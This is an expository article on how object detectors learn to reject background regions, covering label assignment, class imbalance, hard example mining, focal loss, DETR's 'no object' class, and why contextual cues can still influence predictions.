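# Background suppression in object detectors: how it is learned and how it fails

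## What object detectors do and what counts as background

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it, each with a location, a class name and a confidence score. Its developers choose the classes before they train it. Suppose a detector trained to find only traffic signs is given an image of a city street with a speed-limit sign, a bus, two people at a crossing and a pharmacy with a green cross over the door. The correct output is one box, around the speed-limit sign. The bus, the people and the pharmacy cross are background, just as the sky and the road surface are. For a detector of vehicles and pedestrians, the bus and the people would be targets and the sign would be background.

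The labels determine what counts as background. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022), a study of why detectors miss objects, defines background as everything outside the list of target classes. If the targets are persons and dogs, then trees, fences and frisbees are all background. *Object Detection with a Unified Label Space from Multiple Datasets* (Zhao, Schulter and colleagues, 2020) gives the definition that matters in training, which is that any region not covered by an annotated box is background for that dataset. In the paper's example, COCO, the standard benchmark for detectors, has no face category, so every face in its photographs is background, or at most part of a "person". Other datasets label faces as targets.

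Street datasets differ a great deal in what they label and what they leave as background. A survey, *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), sorts them by whether their makers labelled pedestrians, cyclists, lanes, signs or traffic lights. Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019), in *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, describe 52,453 street photographs in which annotators boxed 257,543 traffic signs and left the traffic unlabelled. COCO is close to the reverse. Its released categories include cars, buses, people and stop signs, but Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, left out "street sign" because they found it ambiguous and difficult to label. Even two sign datasets can differ. Ertler and colleagues point out that the Chinese benchmark TT100K labels only standard round and triangular signs, so a motorway direction board is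 a target in the Mapillary data and background in the Chinese data. These differences matter to people who build single-purpose detectors. *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* (2026), which presents a detector only for traffic signs, uses sign datasets from China, Bangladesh and Germany and lists transfer from one dataset to another among its limitations.

When background is defined as whatever the labels leave out, objects that annotators missed count as background. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) examined the 100 most confident detections that Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, made on COCO where the labels showed no object. Bad annotation explained 50 of them. Some were plain oversights, such as unlabelled doughnuts, and others were matters of opinion, such as whether a mannequin is a person. *TIDE* also found that detections where no object was labelled were the main type of error on Pascal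 VOC, a sparsely labelled dataset, and almost vanished on LVIS, which labels over 1,200 classes in COCO's own photographs. This fits the idea that many "hallucinated" objects are real but unlabelled, though the LVIS result is weaker evidence than it looks because the LVIS scoring rules ignore most false alarms.

### From pixels to boxes

An image classifier gives an answer for the image as a whole. For the street photograph, it can output "traffic sign: present" without determining whether the bus is a sign. A detector has to determine that for the bus and for every other place in the image where a sign might be. Miller and colleagues describe the steps that most detectors have in common, which the street photograph can illustrate.

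The image first passes through the backbone, a deep network that developers usually take from an image classifier. The backbone turns the pixels into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a vector of numbers describing its part of the image. Most modern detectors produce several maps at different scales, so they can detect distant signs on one map and nearby signs on another.

The next step is to set the candidate boxes, the locations and sizes that the detector will score. In the classic designs these are anchors, a dense grid of preset rectangles with different centres, sizes and proportions. Miller and colleagues count 163,206 anchors for a 640 by 480 pixel image in RetinaNet, a well-known detector from 2017. A few cover the speed-limit sign well, some more partly overlap it, and nearly all the others lie on the bus, the shopfront, the road or the sky.

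Two small networks then process each candidate. The box regressor predicts how to shift and stretch the rectangle to fit an object tightly. The classifier outputs a confidence score for each target class and, in many designs, one for "background"; designs without a background output indicate background by giving every target class a low score. The detector drops any candidate in which no target class reaches a set threshold (0.3 in the experiments of Miller and colleagues), so classifying a region as background just means outputting no box for it.

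Several candidate boxes around the speed-limit sign will probably remain, all of them correct. A last step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the most confident box and deletes others of the same class that overlap it heavily. Despite its name, this fixed rule for removing duplicates is unrelated to background suppression, which is the learned tendency to give non-target content little influence on the output.

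Detectors fall into three families. In a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN, a region proposal network first scores every anchor for "objectness", the likelihood that it holds an object of any target class, and passes only the best to the classifier (1,000 in the same count). The detector therefore has two chances to reject the bus. A one-stage detector such as RetinaNet or the YOLO series treats every anchor as a proposal and leaves all the filtering to the classifier. Transformer detectors, beginning with DETR in 2020, replace the anchors with a fixed set of learned query vectors, each of which yields one object or "no object". According to *DMAT* (2025), a paper on detection through turbulent air, DETR also needs no duplicate removal, because its training pairs each labelled object with a single prediction. Some detectors are borderline cases, such as one-stage detectors that predict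 a box directly at each cell of the feature map, without anchors. The old rule of thumb that one-stage detectors are faster and two-stage detectors more accurate has weakened; *Human Scanpath Prediction in Target-Present Visual Search with Semantic-Foveal Bayesian Attention* (2025) describes one-stage detectors as faster and, increasingly, more accurate.

In all three families, the features inside a candidate box also depend on pixels outside it. Each cell of a feature map has a receptive field, the area of the input image whose pixels can affect the cell's value, and in a deep network this area is large. Kayhan and van Gemert (2022) showed the effect in *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* by painting the object's whole bounding box black. R-CNN, the oldest deep two-stage detector, crops each candidate out of the image before the network processes it, so its input was only a black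 square, and it classified the object at chance, about 1.3% for 80 classes. Faster R-CNN crops its candidates from the feature map, after the backbone has mixed in information from the surrounding pixels, and it stayed far above chance. Because the object's own pixels were gone, the remaining information had to come from outside the box or from its outline. Part of Faster R-CNN's advantage may have come from the size and proportions of the black rectangle, which it could still pick up and R-CNN could not.

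### How to score a detector

To decide whether a predicted box is correct, evaluators compare it with the annotated box by intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of the overlap}}{\text{area that the two boxes cover together}}$$

If the speed-limit sign measures 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right, the overlap is 8,000 pixels and the union is 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 50 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.33. Under the usual threshold of 0.5, the first box counts as a true positive. The second is a false positive, a reported object that is not there. Unless another box reaches the threshold, the sign is also a false negative, a target that the detector missed.

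Precision is the fraction of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the fraction of targets found. Both depend on where one sets the confidence threshold, so the usual summary, average precision (AP), covers all thresholds at once. Evaluators sort the detections of one class from most to least confident, walk down the list, and add up the precision at each step, weighted by the gain in recall:

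$$\text{AP} = \sum_k (r_k - r_{k-1})\, p_k$$

For example, a test set holds four signs, and the detector reports three of them plus a shop logo, which is background. If the logo ranks third in confidence, AP is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. If it ranks last, AP is 0.75. A background region reported with low confidence therefore lowers AP only slightly, if at all. The mean of AP over classes is mAP, which COCO also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

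AP doesn't separate types of error, so Bolya and colleagues sort errors into six: wrong class, poor location, both at once, duplicate, missed object, and background error, meaning a detection whose IoU with every labelled object is at most 0.1. Adeniji (2026), in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, applies this scheme to blood smears, where white blood cells are the background objects suspected of causing false positives. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) explains that AP cannot be computed directly for vision-language models that return boxes without confidence scores, but the scheme can still be used for them.

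### Rejecting a region and ignoring the surroundings

The claim that a detector "ignores the background" can mean two things, and most confusion on this subject comes from failing to distinguish them.

One is rejecting background regions, which means scoring a candidate box below the threshold when it contains no target. In the street photograph, the detector should output nothing for the boxes on the bus and the pharmacy cross. It fails if it labels the pharmacy cross as a traffic sign. The hard cases are look-alikes. Ertler and colleagues note that advertisements, banners and billboards are easily confused with signs, and their annotators had a special tag, "dummy", for car stickers and reflections that resemble a sign.

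The other is independence from surrounding context, which is every pixel outside the target, including other objects. Here the candidate box contains a real sign, and the test is whether its score changes when something else in the image changes. Suppose the speed-limit sign scores 0.9, and someone edits the bus out of the picture without changing the sign's pixels. If the score stays at 0.9, the detector passes. If it drops to 0.25, the detector fails, and with a threshold of 0.3 the sign is dropped from the output.

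Kayhan and van Gemert tested how much detectors rely on an object's surroundings by blacking out everything around the object in COCO photographs. The effect varied greatly by class. Faster R-CNN's performance fell 61% on bottles but rose 2% on sinks. When they blacked out the object instead, both Faster R-CNN and YOLO could still identify traffic lights. Blacking out pixels is a crude substitute for changing the scene, since no real photograph looks like that, but the results show that pixels outside the object affect the score.

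A detector can have either property without the other. R-CNN comes close to independence by design because it processes only the crop, which includes a little background in the corners of the box, but this doesn't prevent it from mistaking a sticker for a sign. Another detector might never raise a false alarm on a bus or billboard and still miss real signs in unusual places. AP counts failures of region rejection as false positives, but it would not reveal this dependence on surroundings because it scores each target only in the setting where it was photographed. Testing for independence requires changing the surroundings while keeping the target fixed.

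Miller and colleagues traced each missed object on COCO to the step that caused the miss. By far the largest group were objects that a candidate box had located correctly but the classifier then scored as background. They made up 58.2% of the misses for Faster R-CNN and 77.9% for RetinaNet, which has no proposal stage to do part of the filtering. Detectors therefore err by rejecting objects as well as by accepting background. The analysis cannot show why these objects scored low. The object itself may have looked like background because it was small, dark or half hidden, or its surroundings may have lowered its score. These two causes are hardest to tell apart in missed objects, because the detector's output is the same in both cases.

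### Three meanings of "attention"

Much writing on this subject refers to a detector's "attention" and describes it as "leaking" into the background. The word has at least three meanings. In the study of vision, it means where people look and what they notice. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way when describing how familiar arrangements of objects guide a person's eyes to the relevant part of a scene. People also use it loosely for the bright areas of a heatmap that estimates how much each image region contributed to a prediction. In a transformer, it is a technical term for the numbers that set how strongly the vector for one part of the image draws on the vectors for other parts.

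From here on, "gaze" refers to people, "attribution map" to the heatmap, and "attention weights" to the numbers inside a transformer. The last two are easy to confuse because both can be drawn as a heatmap over the image. But an attention weight describes how vectors are mixed at one layer, and a large one on the bus does not by itself establish that removing the bus would change the sign's score. "Background leakage" means any measurable influence of non-target content on a prediction, whether or not it is harmful.

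## How the training loss teaches a detector to reject background regions

A detector learns to reject background regions from the same annotations that teach it to find targets. In a photo of a speed-limit sign and a bus, the annotators of a sign dataset draw a box around only the sign. The training program then uses regions outside the box, including those on the bus, as thousands of examples of "not a sign".

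### From labelled boxes to a weight update

Training repeats the following cycle many thousands of times. The network scores the candidate boxes in a training image, and the training program labels each candidate by comparing it with the annotated boxes. A loss function reduces the gap between scores and labels to a single number, and the optimiser adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower that number.

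Label assignment, the step that labels regions as object or background for training, determines what the network learns to treat as background. Classic anchor-based detectors label anchors purely by their overlap with labelled objects. RetinaNet, introduced in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017), gives an anchor the class of an object if their IoU is at least 0.5, labels it background if its IoU with every object is below 0.4, and leaves it out of the loss if it falls in between. The region proposal network in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) has a wider neutral zone. It labels anchors above 0.7 as objects and anchors below 0.3 as background, and ignores the rest. However, the anchor that overlaps most with an object always counts as a match, so every object has a positive example.

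If the two shifted boxes around the speed-limit sign are anchors, RetinaNet's rule labels the one with an IoU of 0.67 "sign", while Faster R-CNN's ignores it unless it is the best match for the sign. RetinaNet's rule labels the one with an IoU of 0.33 "background", even though half of it shows the sign. Both rules label an anchor on the bus "background" because its IoU is zero. The background examples used in training therefore include many boxes that contain part of a target, and these teach the detector to give higher scores to boxes that fit better. They also include any sign that the annotators overlooked.

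Next comes the classification loss. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. For an anchor on the sign, $p$ is the score for "sign". For an anchor on the bus, it is one minus that score. The standard loss is cross-entropy:

$$\text{CE} = -\log p$$

If the detector gives the bus a sign score of 0.01, $p$ is 0.99 and the loss is about 0.01, whereas a sign score of 0.8 for the pharmacy cross makes $p$ 0.2 and the loss 1.6. RetinaNet has one output per target class and none for background, so a background anchor's label is all zeros, and training pushes down every class score on that anchor.

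Backpropagation then computes how much each weight contributed to the loss. At the classifier's output, before the function that converts it to a probability, the gradient of cross-entropy has size $1-p$. The gradient that lowers the sign score therefore has size 0.01 for the bus anchor and 0.8 for the pharmacy cross. It passes back through the classifier and the backbone to all the weights that helped produce the score. Background anchors don't train the box regressor, because Ren and colleagues multiply the regression loss by the anchor's label, which is zero for background.

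### Why background dominates

COCO images contain about seven labelled objects on average, and RetinaNet scores on the order of 100,000 anchors in each image. Several anchors can match the same object, but Lin and colleagues still put the imbalance at around 1,000 background anchors for each anchor that matches an object. The imbalance was larger in older detectors that slid a window across the image. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) cites up to 100,000 background examples per object for those detectors, compared with about 70 for detectors that start from a short list of proposals.

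Nearly all of these background examples are easy. A patch of sky doesn't look like a sign, and after a little training the network gives it a score near zero. The patch's loss is then small but not zero, and 100,000 small losses add up to more than a handful of large ones. As a result, the updates mainly lower the sky's score from 0.01 to 0.001, while the signs the network can't yet recognise hardly affect the weights.

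The imbalance can wreck training at the very first step. A freshly initialised classifier gives every anchor a probability of about 0.5, which means a loss of 0.69 each, or roughly 69,000 over 100,000 background anchors (for a single target class). When Lin and colleagues first tried to train RetinaNet this way, training diverged. They then changed only the starting bias of the last layer, to

$$b = -\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}, \qquad \pi = 0.01,$$

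which makes every anchor start with an object probability of about 0.01. The initial background loss falls from 69,000 to about 1,005, and with no other change RetinaNet trained to a respectable AP of 30.2 on COCO. In other words, RetinaNet rejects the whole image before it has seen any data, and training has to teach it the exceptions.

### Choosing which candidates to train on

The low starting probability stabilises training but doesn't remove the imbalance. Faster R-CNN deals with the imbalance by sampling. A typical image of 1,000 by 600 pixels yields about 20,000 anchors. Ren and colleagues discard those that cross the image border, because training did not converge with them, and about 6,000 remain. Faster R-CNN then draws 256 of these at random, up to half of which may be objects. Few images have 128 anchors that match objects, so background anchors fill the remaining places. The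 second stage, taken from the earlier Fast R-CNN, trains on 128 proposals from two images and aims for one object to every three background boxes. When Shrivastava and colleagues removed or raised this object-to-background ratio in Fast R-CNN, accuracy fell by about 3 points of mAP.

Random sampling fixes the proportions but ignores difficulty. If 250 of an image's 6,000 background anchors are sampled, each has about a 4% chance of selection. If ten of those 6,000 cover the pharmacy cross, on average fewer than one of the ten enters the loss each time the photograph is used, and nearly everything else in the sample is road, wall and sky. *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) reports that, as expected, detectors trained on random background samples tend to produce more false alarms on hard negatives, the background regions that resemble a target.

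Fast R-CNN partly addressed this by using only background proposals with an IoU of at least 0.1 with some object, on the theory that regions near a target are the confusing ones. This rule works poorly for the street photograph, because the pharmacy cross doesn't overlap the speed-limit sign at all and so would never become a training example. Shrivastava and colleagues criticize the rule more generally for ignoring background regions that are rare but difficult.

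Their own method, online hard example mining, revives an older idea. In the mid-1990s Sung and Poggio trained a face detector, ran it, collected its false alarms, added these to the training set as background and trained again. Deep networks made that cycle impractical, because they learn from hundreds of thousands of small updates and stopping to search for false alarms would slow everything down. Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that there is no need to stop, since every image already holds thousands of candidates. At each step their program does the following:

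1. It runs all the proposals from two images, about 4,000, through the network and computes the loss of each.
2. It removes any proposal that overlaps a higher-loss one with an IoU above 0.7, so that one bad region can't fill the whole batch.
3. It keeps the 128 proposals with the highest loss and updates the weights from these alone.

Selecting candidates by difficulty removes the need for a fixed ratio of objects to background. If the network did poorly on objects, their loss would rise until they took up more of the batch. On Pascal VOC 2007, mAP rose from 67.2 to 69.9, and on COCO, AP rose from 19.7 to 22.6. Each training step took longer, increasing from 0.57 to 1.00 seconds on the larger of the two networks tested. Part of the gain on VOC may come from using more of the background, since training on 2,048 candidates at a time with no selection by difficulty, and a retuned learning rate,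 reached 68.7.

### Focal loss

Hard example mining throws the easy candidates away. Focal loss keeps every candidate and shrinks the contribution of the easy ones:

$$\text{FL} = -\alpha\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

The factor $(1-p)^\gamma$ is close to one when the classifier is badly wrong and close to zero when it is confidently right. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weight falls, and when $\gamma = 0$ the factor is always one. The other factor is a fixed weight, $\alpha$ for objects and $1-\alpha$ for background. Lin and colleagues found that $\gamma = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.25$ worked best.

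An example without $\alpha$ shows the size of the effect. Suppose an image has 100,000 easy background boxes at $p = 0.99$ and ten hard objects at $p = 0.1$. Under cross-entropy, each background box adds 0.01005 to the loss and each object adds 2.303. Focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ multiplies each background box's loss by $0.01^2$, or 0.0001, and each object's by $0.9^2$, or 0.81. Training updates the weights using the gradients at the classifier's output. The table adds up the sizes of these gradients, calculated from the derivatives in the paper's appendix.

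| | 100,000 easy background boxes | 10 hard objects |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss, cross-entropy | 1,005 | 23 |
| Total loss, focal loss | 0.10 | 18.7 |
| Total gradient, cross-entropy | 1,000 | 9 |
| Total gradient, focal loss | 0.30 | 11.0 |

The objects supply about 2% of the loss under cross-entropy and over 99% under focal loss. Hard background regions also keep most of their weight under focal loss. The pharmacy cross at $p = 0.2$ contributes $0.64 \times 1.61$, or about 1.03, ten times as much as all 100,000 easy boxes combined. Lin and colleagues sampled a trained model's scores on about ten million background windows and found a similar concentration. With $\gamma = 2$, a small fraction of the windows accounted for the vast majority of the background loss.

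A class weight $\alpha$ alone can't distinguish hard background from easy background. At its best setting it raised AP only from 30.2 to 31.1, and raising $\alpha$ to 0.99 lowered AP to 28.7. This is probably because a class weight shrinks the loss on hard background, such as the pharmacy cross, by the same factor as the loss on easy background, such as the sky. Adding the focusing factor raised AP to 34.0. The best $\alpha$ then dropped to 0.25, which gives objects less weight than background. Objects no longer need extra weight because the focusing factor has already removed most of the loss from easy background.

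On RetinaNet with a larger backbone, focal loss reached an AP of 36.0, compared with 32.8 for the best version of online hard example mining. RetinaNet is a dense detector, so focal loss may not beat mining by as much in the two-stage detectors for which Shrivastava and colleagues designed mining. The exact formula of focal loss seems to matter little, since a differently shaped loss that also gave low weight to well-classified examples scored within 0.2 AP points of focal loss.

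Focal loss reduces the influence of easy background examples on training. It does not make the network focus on the object and away from its surroundings, though its name and the way people describe it can suggest this. The factor $(1-p)^\gamma$ is one number per candidate box and carries no information about which pixels or features inside the network produced the score. If the score for a candidate on the speed-limit sign depends partly on the bus, focal loss scales the whole example up or down without changing how much of the evidence comes from the bus. Which features gain or lose weight depends on how well they predict the label over the training data. When Lin and colleagues write of "focusing nearly all attention away from easy negatives", "attention" means a share of the training loss, not attribution maps or attention weights.

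### The "no object" class in DETR

DETR uses queries instead of anchors, so it has no preset boxes to compare with the labels. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) therefore pairs each labelled object with a different prediction. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the pairing with the lowest total mismatch. A pair's mismatch is lower when the predicted probability of the correct class is higher and when the two boxes agree better. Every unpaired prediction gets the label "no object".

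The imbalance is milder here because there are far fewer candidates. With 100 queries and seven objects, 93 predictions would be labeled "no object". Carion and colleagues divide the classification loss on these by ten, so together they weigh about as much as 9.3 ordinary examples, against seven for the objects. They compare this with the sampling in Faster R-CNN, and it has the same limitation, because it reduces the loss equally for a query on empty sky and a query on the pharmacy cross.

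"No object" also means something slightly different from "background". Suppose two DETR queries both produce a good box around the speed-limit sign. RetinaNet would label two such anchors "sign" and use non-maximum suppression to delete the duplicate. DETR matches the sign to one query and trains the other to output "no object", even though its box contains the sign. A query's "no object" score therefore depends partly on the image and partly on the other queries' predictions, so a low object score from one query is weak evidence that the network failed to recognise the object in its box.

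### What detectors of 2025 and 2026 use

Recent detectors have changed label assignment more than they have changed the loss on background. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), which presents the current version of the widely used YOLO series, describes a "task-aligned" assignment. It limits possible matches to locations whose centre lies inside a labelled box, then ranks them by how well the network predicts class and position. The labels therefore change as the network improves, whereas an anchor in RetinaNet keeps the same label throughout training.

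This rule can fail for very small objects. The centres lie on a grid, and a distant sign a few pixels wide may fall between them and match nothing. According to *Ultralytics YOLO26*, such an object then contributes no training signal for its class or position. Worse, if unmatched locations count as background, the network learns to reject the place where the sign is. YOLO26 enlarges tiny boxes when searching for matching locations and uses the true box for everything else. Ren and colleagues' 2015 rule that the best-matching anchor always counts as a match guarded against the same problem.

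YOLO26 also trains two output branches at once. One matches many candidates to each object, as RetinaNet does, and the other matches one, as DETR does. *Infectious Bovine Pinkeye Detection Using Computer Vision and Imbalance-Aware Learning* (2026) explains that the first branch dominates early in training, because its many positive examples help the network learn features, and that weight then shifts gradually to the second, which produces the final output. The training loss therefore increasingly teaches the model to reject near-duplicate candidates around an object, which the first branch counts as positives. At the end, the model keeps the predictions with the highest class scores, according to the overview *YOLO26* (2026).

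DETR's descendants have replaced the fixed one-tenth weight with focal loss. *Better Matching, Less Forgetting* (2026) uses the loss of Deformable DETR, a faster successor to DETR, and trains all unmatched predictions as background with standard focal loss. *Integrating Diverse Assignment Strategies into DETRs* (2026) uses ordinary cross-entropy for matched predictions, with a target between zero and one that reflects the quality of the match. It keeps focal loss for unmatched predictions, explicitly because of the imbalance. In *Beyond Hungarian*, Qiu, Li and Long (2026) drop the explicit pairing step and let the network learn which query corresponds to which object by using the encoded labels to probe the queries. They report that this cuts matching time by more than 50% and gives better accuracy than existing methods. These papers are a small sample of current work, but they all keep the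 basic arrangement, in which a labelled object pulls some candidates towards its class and the loss pushes the others towards "nothing here".

### What the loss leaves unconstrained

These methods do teach detectors to reject background, but estimates of the remaining error depend on how it is measured. Borji and Iranmanesh (2019), in *Empirical Upper Bound in Object Detection and More*, conclude that confusion with background or with other classes is the largest source of error. Their table for COCO seems to overstate this error. For the detector FCOS, it shows AP rising from 42.8 to 69.6 when false detections are removed, but the first figure is averaged over strict and lenient IoU thresholds, while the second uses only the lenient threshold of 0.5. At that threshold FCOS starts from 62.6, so the gain is 7 points, about half of the 14.6 points gained by filling in missed objects. This fits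 better with the finding of Miller and colleagues that detectors often locate an object correctly and then score it as background.

Independence from the surroundings is another matter, because nothing in the loss refers to it. Leaving out the box-regression part, every loss described above has the form

$$L = \sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(s_i(x),\,y_i\big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $s_i(x)$ the score of candidate $i$, $y_i$ its label and $w_i$ a weight. Sampling sets some of the weights to zero, hard example mining sets most of them to zero, and focal loss and DETR vary them in their own ways. But each term compares one score with one label in one image. Independence is a relation between two images, $x$ and $x'$, that show the same sign in different surroundings, and it requires $s_i(x)$ and $s_i(x')$ to be nearly equal. A loss that enforced it would need a term for the difference between the two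 scores, and none of these has one.

In a training set of street scenes, most boxes are background examples that contain no sign, so a detector that reports a sign whenever the image contains a road and a bus incurs a loss on each of those boxes. The loss therefore prevents the detector from treating the surroundings as sufficient for a detection, but not from treating them as necessary. If all the training signs stand beside roads, a detector that reports a sign only when the box contains a sign and the image also contains a road has the same loss as one that examines only the sign. The two would differ on a sign in a warehouse, but the training set has no such photograph.

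A detector that uses the road can even reach a lower loss than one that ignores it. Cross-entropy keeps falling as $p$ rises towards one, so any evidence that makes a correct answer more confident lowers the loss. Suppose a distant, blurred sign scores 0.6 on its own pixels and 0.9 when the network also takes the road into account. The loss on that example drops from 0.51 to 0.11. As long as the association between signs and roads holds in the training data, using the road improves the predictions, and gradient descent will tend to learn to use it. Hard example mining and focal loss might strengthen this tendency because they give more weight to difficult objects, whose own pixels are often the least informative, but none of the experiments described here tests this.

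There is some evidence that ordinarily trained detectors learn such associations. In *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, Cao and Johnson (2021) inverted detectors by adjusting the pixels of an artificial image until a trained detector reported a chosen set of boxes. A full inversion requires the detector to count the chosen regions as objects and dismiss all others as background. When Cao and Johnson dropped the second requirement and specified only one object, the results showed that the detectors had learned standard groupings of objects that often appear together. They took this as a sign that detectors rely heavily on context, but called it a hypothesis. Their caution is right, because an artificial image shows what can raise a score but doesn't show how much the same content matters in a photograph.

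Borji and Iranmanesh placed single COCO objects on a plain white canvas. FCOS detected large objects about as well on the canvas as in the original photographs, with an AP of 55.2 against 54.5, but its AP for small objects fell from 26.5 to 8.5. A white canvas is unlike anything in the training set, which could itself lower AP, but it would be odd for that to leave large objects unaffected. When they instead erased the background and left all the labelled objects in place, the AP for small objects fell only to 22.1. The neighbouring objects may therefore have supplied much of the evidence missing from the first test, although the two tests also differ in how many objects each image contains.

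Whether a sign detector learns to rely on buses and roads therefore depends on its training data. If the photographs show signs with and without traffic, in streets, fields and car parks, a detector that relies on buses will miss some labelled signs, which increases the loss. If every sign appears in a street, the loss does not push the detector to separate signs from streets.

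## Why irrelevant content loses influence on a prediction

If buses appear as often near traffic signs as away from them, seeing a bus doesn't help a detector predict whether a sign is present, so training tends to leave the bus with little weight. A classifier with only two inputs shows how this happens and how quickly it changes once buses and signs begin to appear together.

### Two cues and their ideal weights

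Suppose a classifier must decide whether an image region contains a sign, and half of all regions do. It receives two yes-or-no cues. The object cue indicates whether the region's own pixels look like a sign, and it is correct 95% of the time. The background cue indicates whether a bus is nearby. It agrees with the label with probability $q$, both for regions with a sign and for regions without one.

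Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, discuss the best way to combine such cues, which Nitzan and Paroush worked out in 1982. If the cues err independently of each other, each should cast a vote for or against "sign" with the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The sum of the votes is the log-odds that the region contains a sign. The object cue has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. The table shows what the bus adds when the region's own pixels look like a sign.

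| How often the bus agrees with the label | Weight of the bus | Confidence in "sign", bus present | Confidence in "sign", bus absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 97.8% | 89.1% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 99.4% | 67.9% |

Removing the bus from the picture changes nothing at 50%, but at 90% it lowers the confidence from 99.4% to about 68%, even though the sign's pixels are the same.

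Gradient descent reduces the bus's weight to zero without an explicit rule for ignoring buses. Suppose the 50% bus starts with a weight of 1. The bus then makes the classifier more confident in some correct answers and less confident in others. The increases in loss outweigh the decreases, so the average cross-entropy is 0.224, compared with 0.199 at a weight of zero, and training lowers the weight.

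With the 90% bus, the same process raises the weight. Using the bus cuts the average loss from 0.199 to 0.119 but changes no yes-or-no decisions, because the object cue always outweighs it (2.94 against 2.20). The classifier is wrong on 5% of regions whether or not it uses the bus. Training can therefore build up a dependence that accuracy on similar data would not reveal.

The dependence on the bus starts to change decisions when the object is hard to see. If blur reduces the reliability of the object cue to 60%, its ideal weight falls to 0.41, while the bus cue, which is 90% reliable, keeps its weight of 2.20. A blurred region that looks like a sign then scores 93% beside a bus and 14% without one. If something hides the sign completely, the object cue has no weight and the score depends only on the bus, at 90% with one and 10% without.

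In real training, the weights come from a finite number of photographs, so a useless cue rarely gets a weight of exactly zero. Among 100 regions, the presence of a bus could easily match the label 55 times by chance, even if buses are unrelated to signs, which would give this cue a weight of 0.20. Among 10,000 regions, an equally likely deviation would give it a weight of only 0.02.

Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the only truly restrictive assumption. Photographs routinely violate it. For instance, night scenes may contain signs as often as day scenes do, so darkness alone doesn't help predict whether a sign is present. But signs look different at night, and a detector that uses the darkness around a sign can interpret the sign's colours better. Background that isn't predictive on its own can therefore still help the network interpret the object.

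The example also treats the presence and absence of the bus as equally informative, which is wrong for detectors. The presence of a cue adds the logarithm of how much more common the cue is with a target than without one, and its absence adds the same logarithm calculated for absence. Suppose 99% of the boxes with a sign come from photographs with a road, but so do 80% of the boxes without a sign, because most of a street photograph is not a sign. Seeing a road then adds only ln(0.99/0.80), or 0.21, while not seeing one adds ln(0.01/0.20), or −3.0, which is enough to cancel the object cue. A road has then become nearly necessary for the detector to report a sign, which the training loss allows.

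### Easy cues come first

The formula gives the weights at which training should end. Gradient descent approaches them gradually, and the cues it learns early affect how well it learns the rest. Once the network gives signs a score of 0.99 from their shape and colour, the cross-entropy gradient from those examples is 0.01, so the network learns little from anything else in them, even a bus that does correlate with signs.

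*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls this gradient starvation. It considers a class with two features found in no other class, one more common than the other. The rarer feature identifies the class perfectly, but the network learns it too slowly to classify an example containing only that feature with high confidence.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that if two features overlap in the training examples and one is stronger, strengthening that one further lowers the network's final response to the other. The proof is for a linearised network, an approximation in which the output of a very wide network depends linearly on its weights, trained with cross-entropy to separate two classes. The paper illustrates the effect with an ordinary small network that classifies points on a plane. When a straight line could just barely separate the two classes, the network used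 only the points' horizontal position. Longer training did not change this, nor did standard regularisation methods such as weight decay and dropout.

Gradient starvation can strengthen or weaken background suppression. If the sign's appearance is easiest to learn, starvation stops the network from learning weaker correlations with buses, and *Gradient Starvation* acknowledges that this can prevent overfitting. If the road is easier to learn than the sign, the sign's details may get too little gradient. This second problem is probably less serious for detectors than for image classifiers, because each street photograph contains many boxes without a sign, and training on them penalises a score based on the road alone.

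An easy cue can also keep some influence after the network has learned a better one. Networks tend to prefer features that are easy to learn, which is known as simplicity bias. In an experiment in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), an easy feature had a predictivity of 0.65 and a hard one 0.9. If these are rates of agreement with the label, the ideal weights are 0.62 and 2.20, so a classifier should always follow the hard feature when the two disagree. The network learned the easy feature first and used it less as it learned the hard one. But its use of the easy feature stayed above chance, and it ended up using the hard feature less than 80% of the time.

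### Averaging over the image

In a deep network, the cues come from different places on the feature map, and the network has to combine them. Many image classifiers do this by global average pooling. They average the feature vectors $h_i$ of all $N$ cells and pass the result to a linear classification head, which multiplies it by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant $b$. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, points out that the head could equally well come before the averaging:

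$$W\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i\Big) + b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(W h_i + b\big)$$

The image's score for a class is therefore the mean of the scores the head would give each cell. Suppose the speed-limit sign fills 4 cells of a 7 by 7 grid, each with a score of 10 for "sign", and the other 45 cells score zero. The image's score is 40/49, or 0.82. If some background cells score slightly above zero and others slightly below, their scores cancel out. But if all 45 score 0.5, they add 0.46, more than half as much as the sign. Irrelevant content loses its influence on the image's score only if its cell scores are close to zero or cancel out, so a small bias shared by many cells still affects the score.

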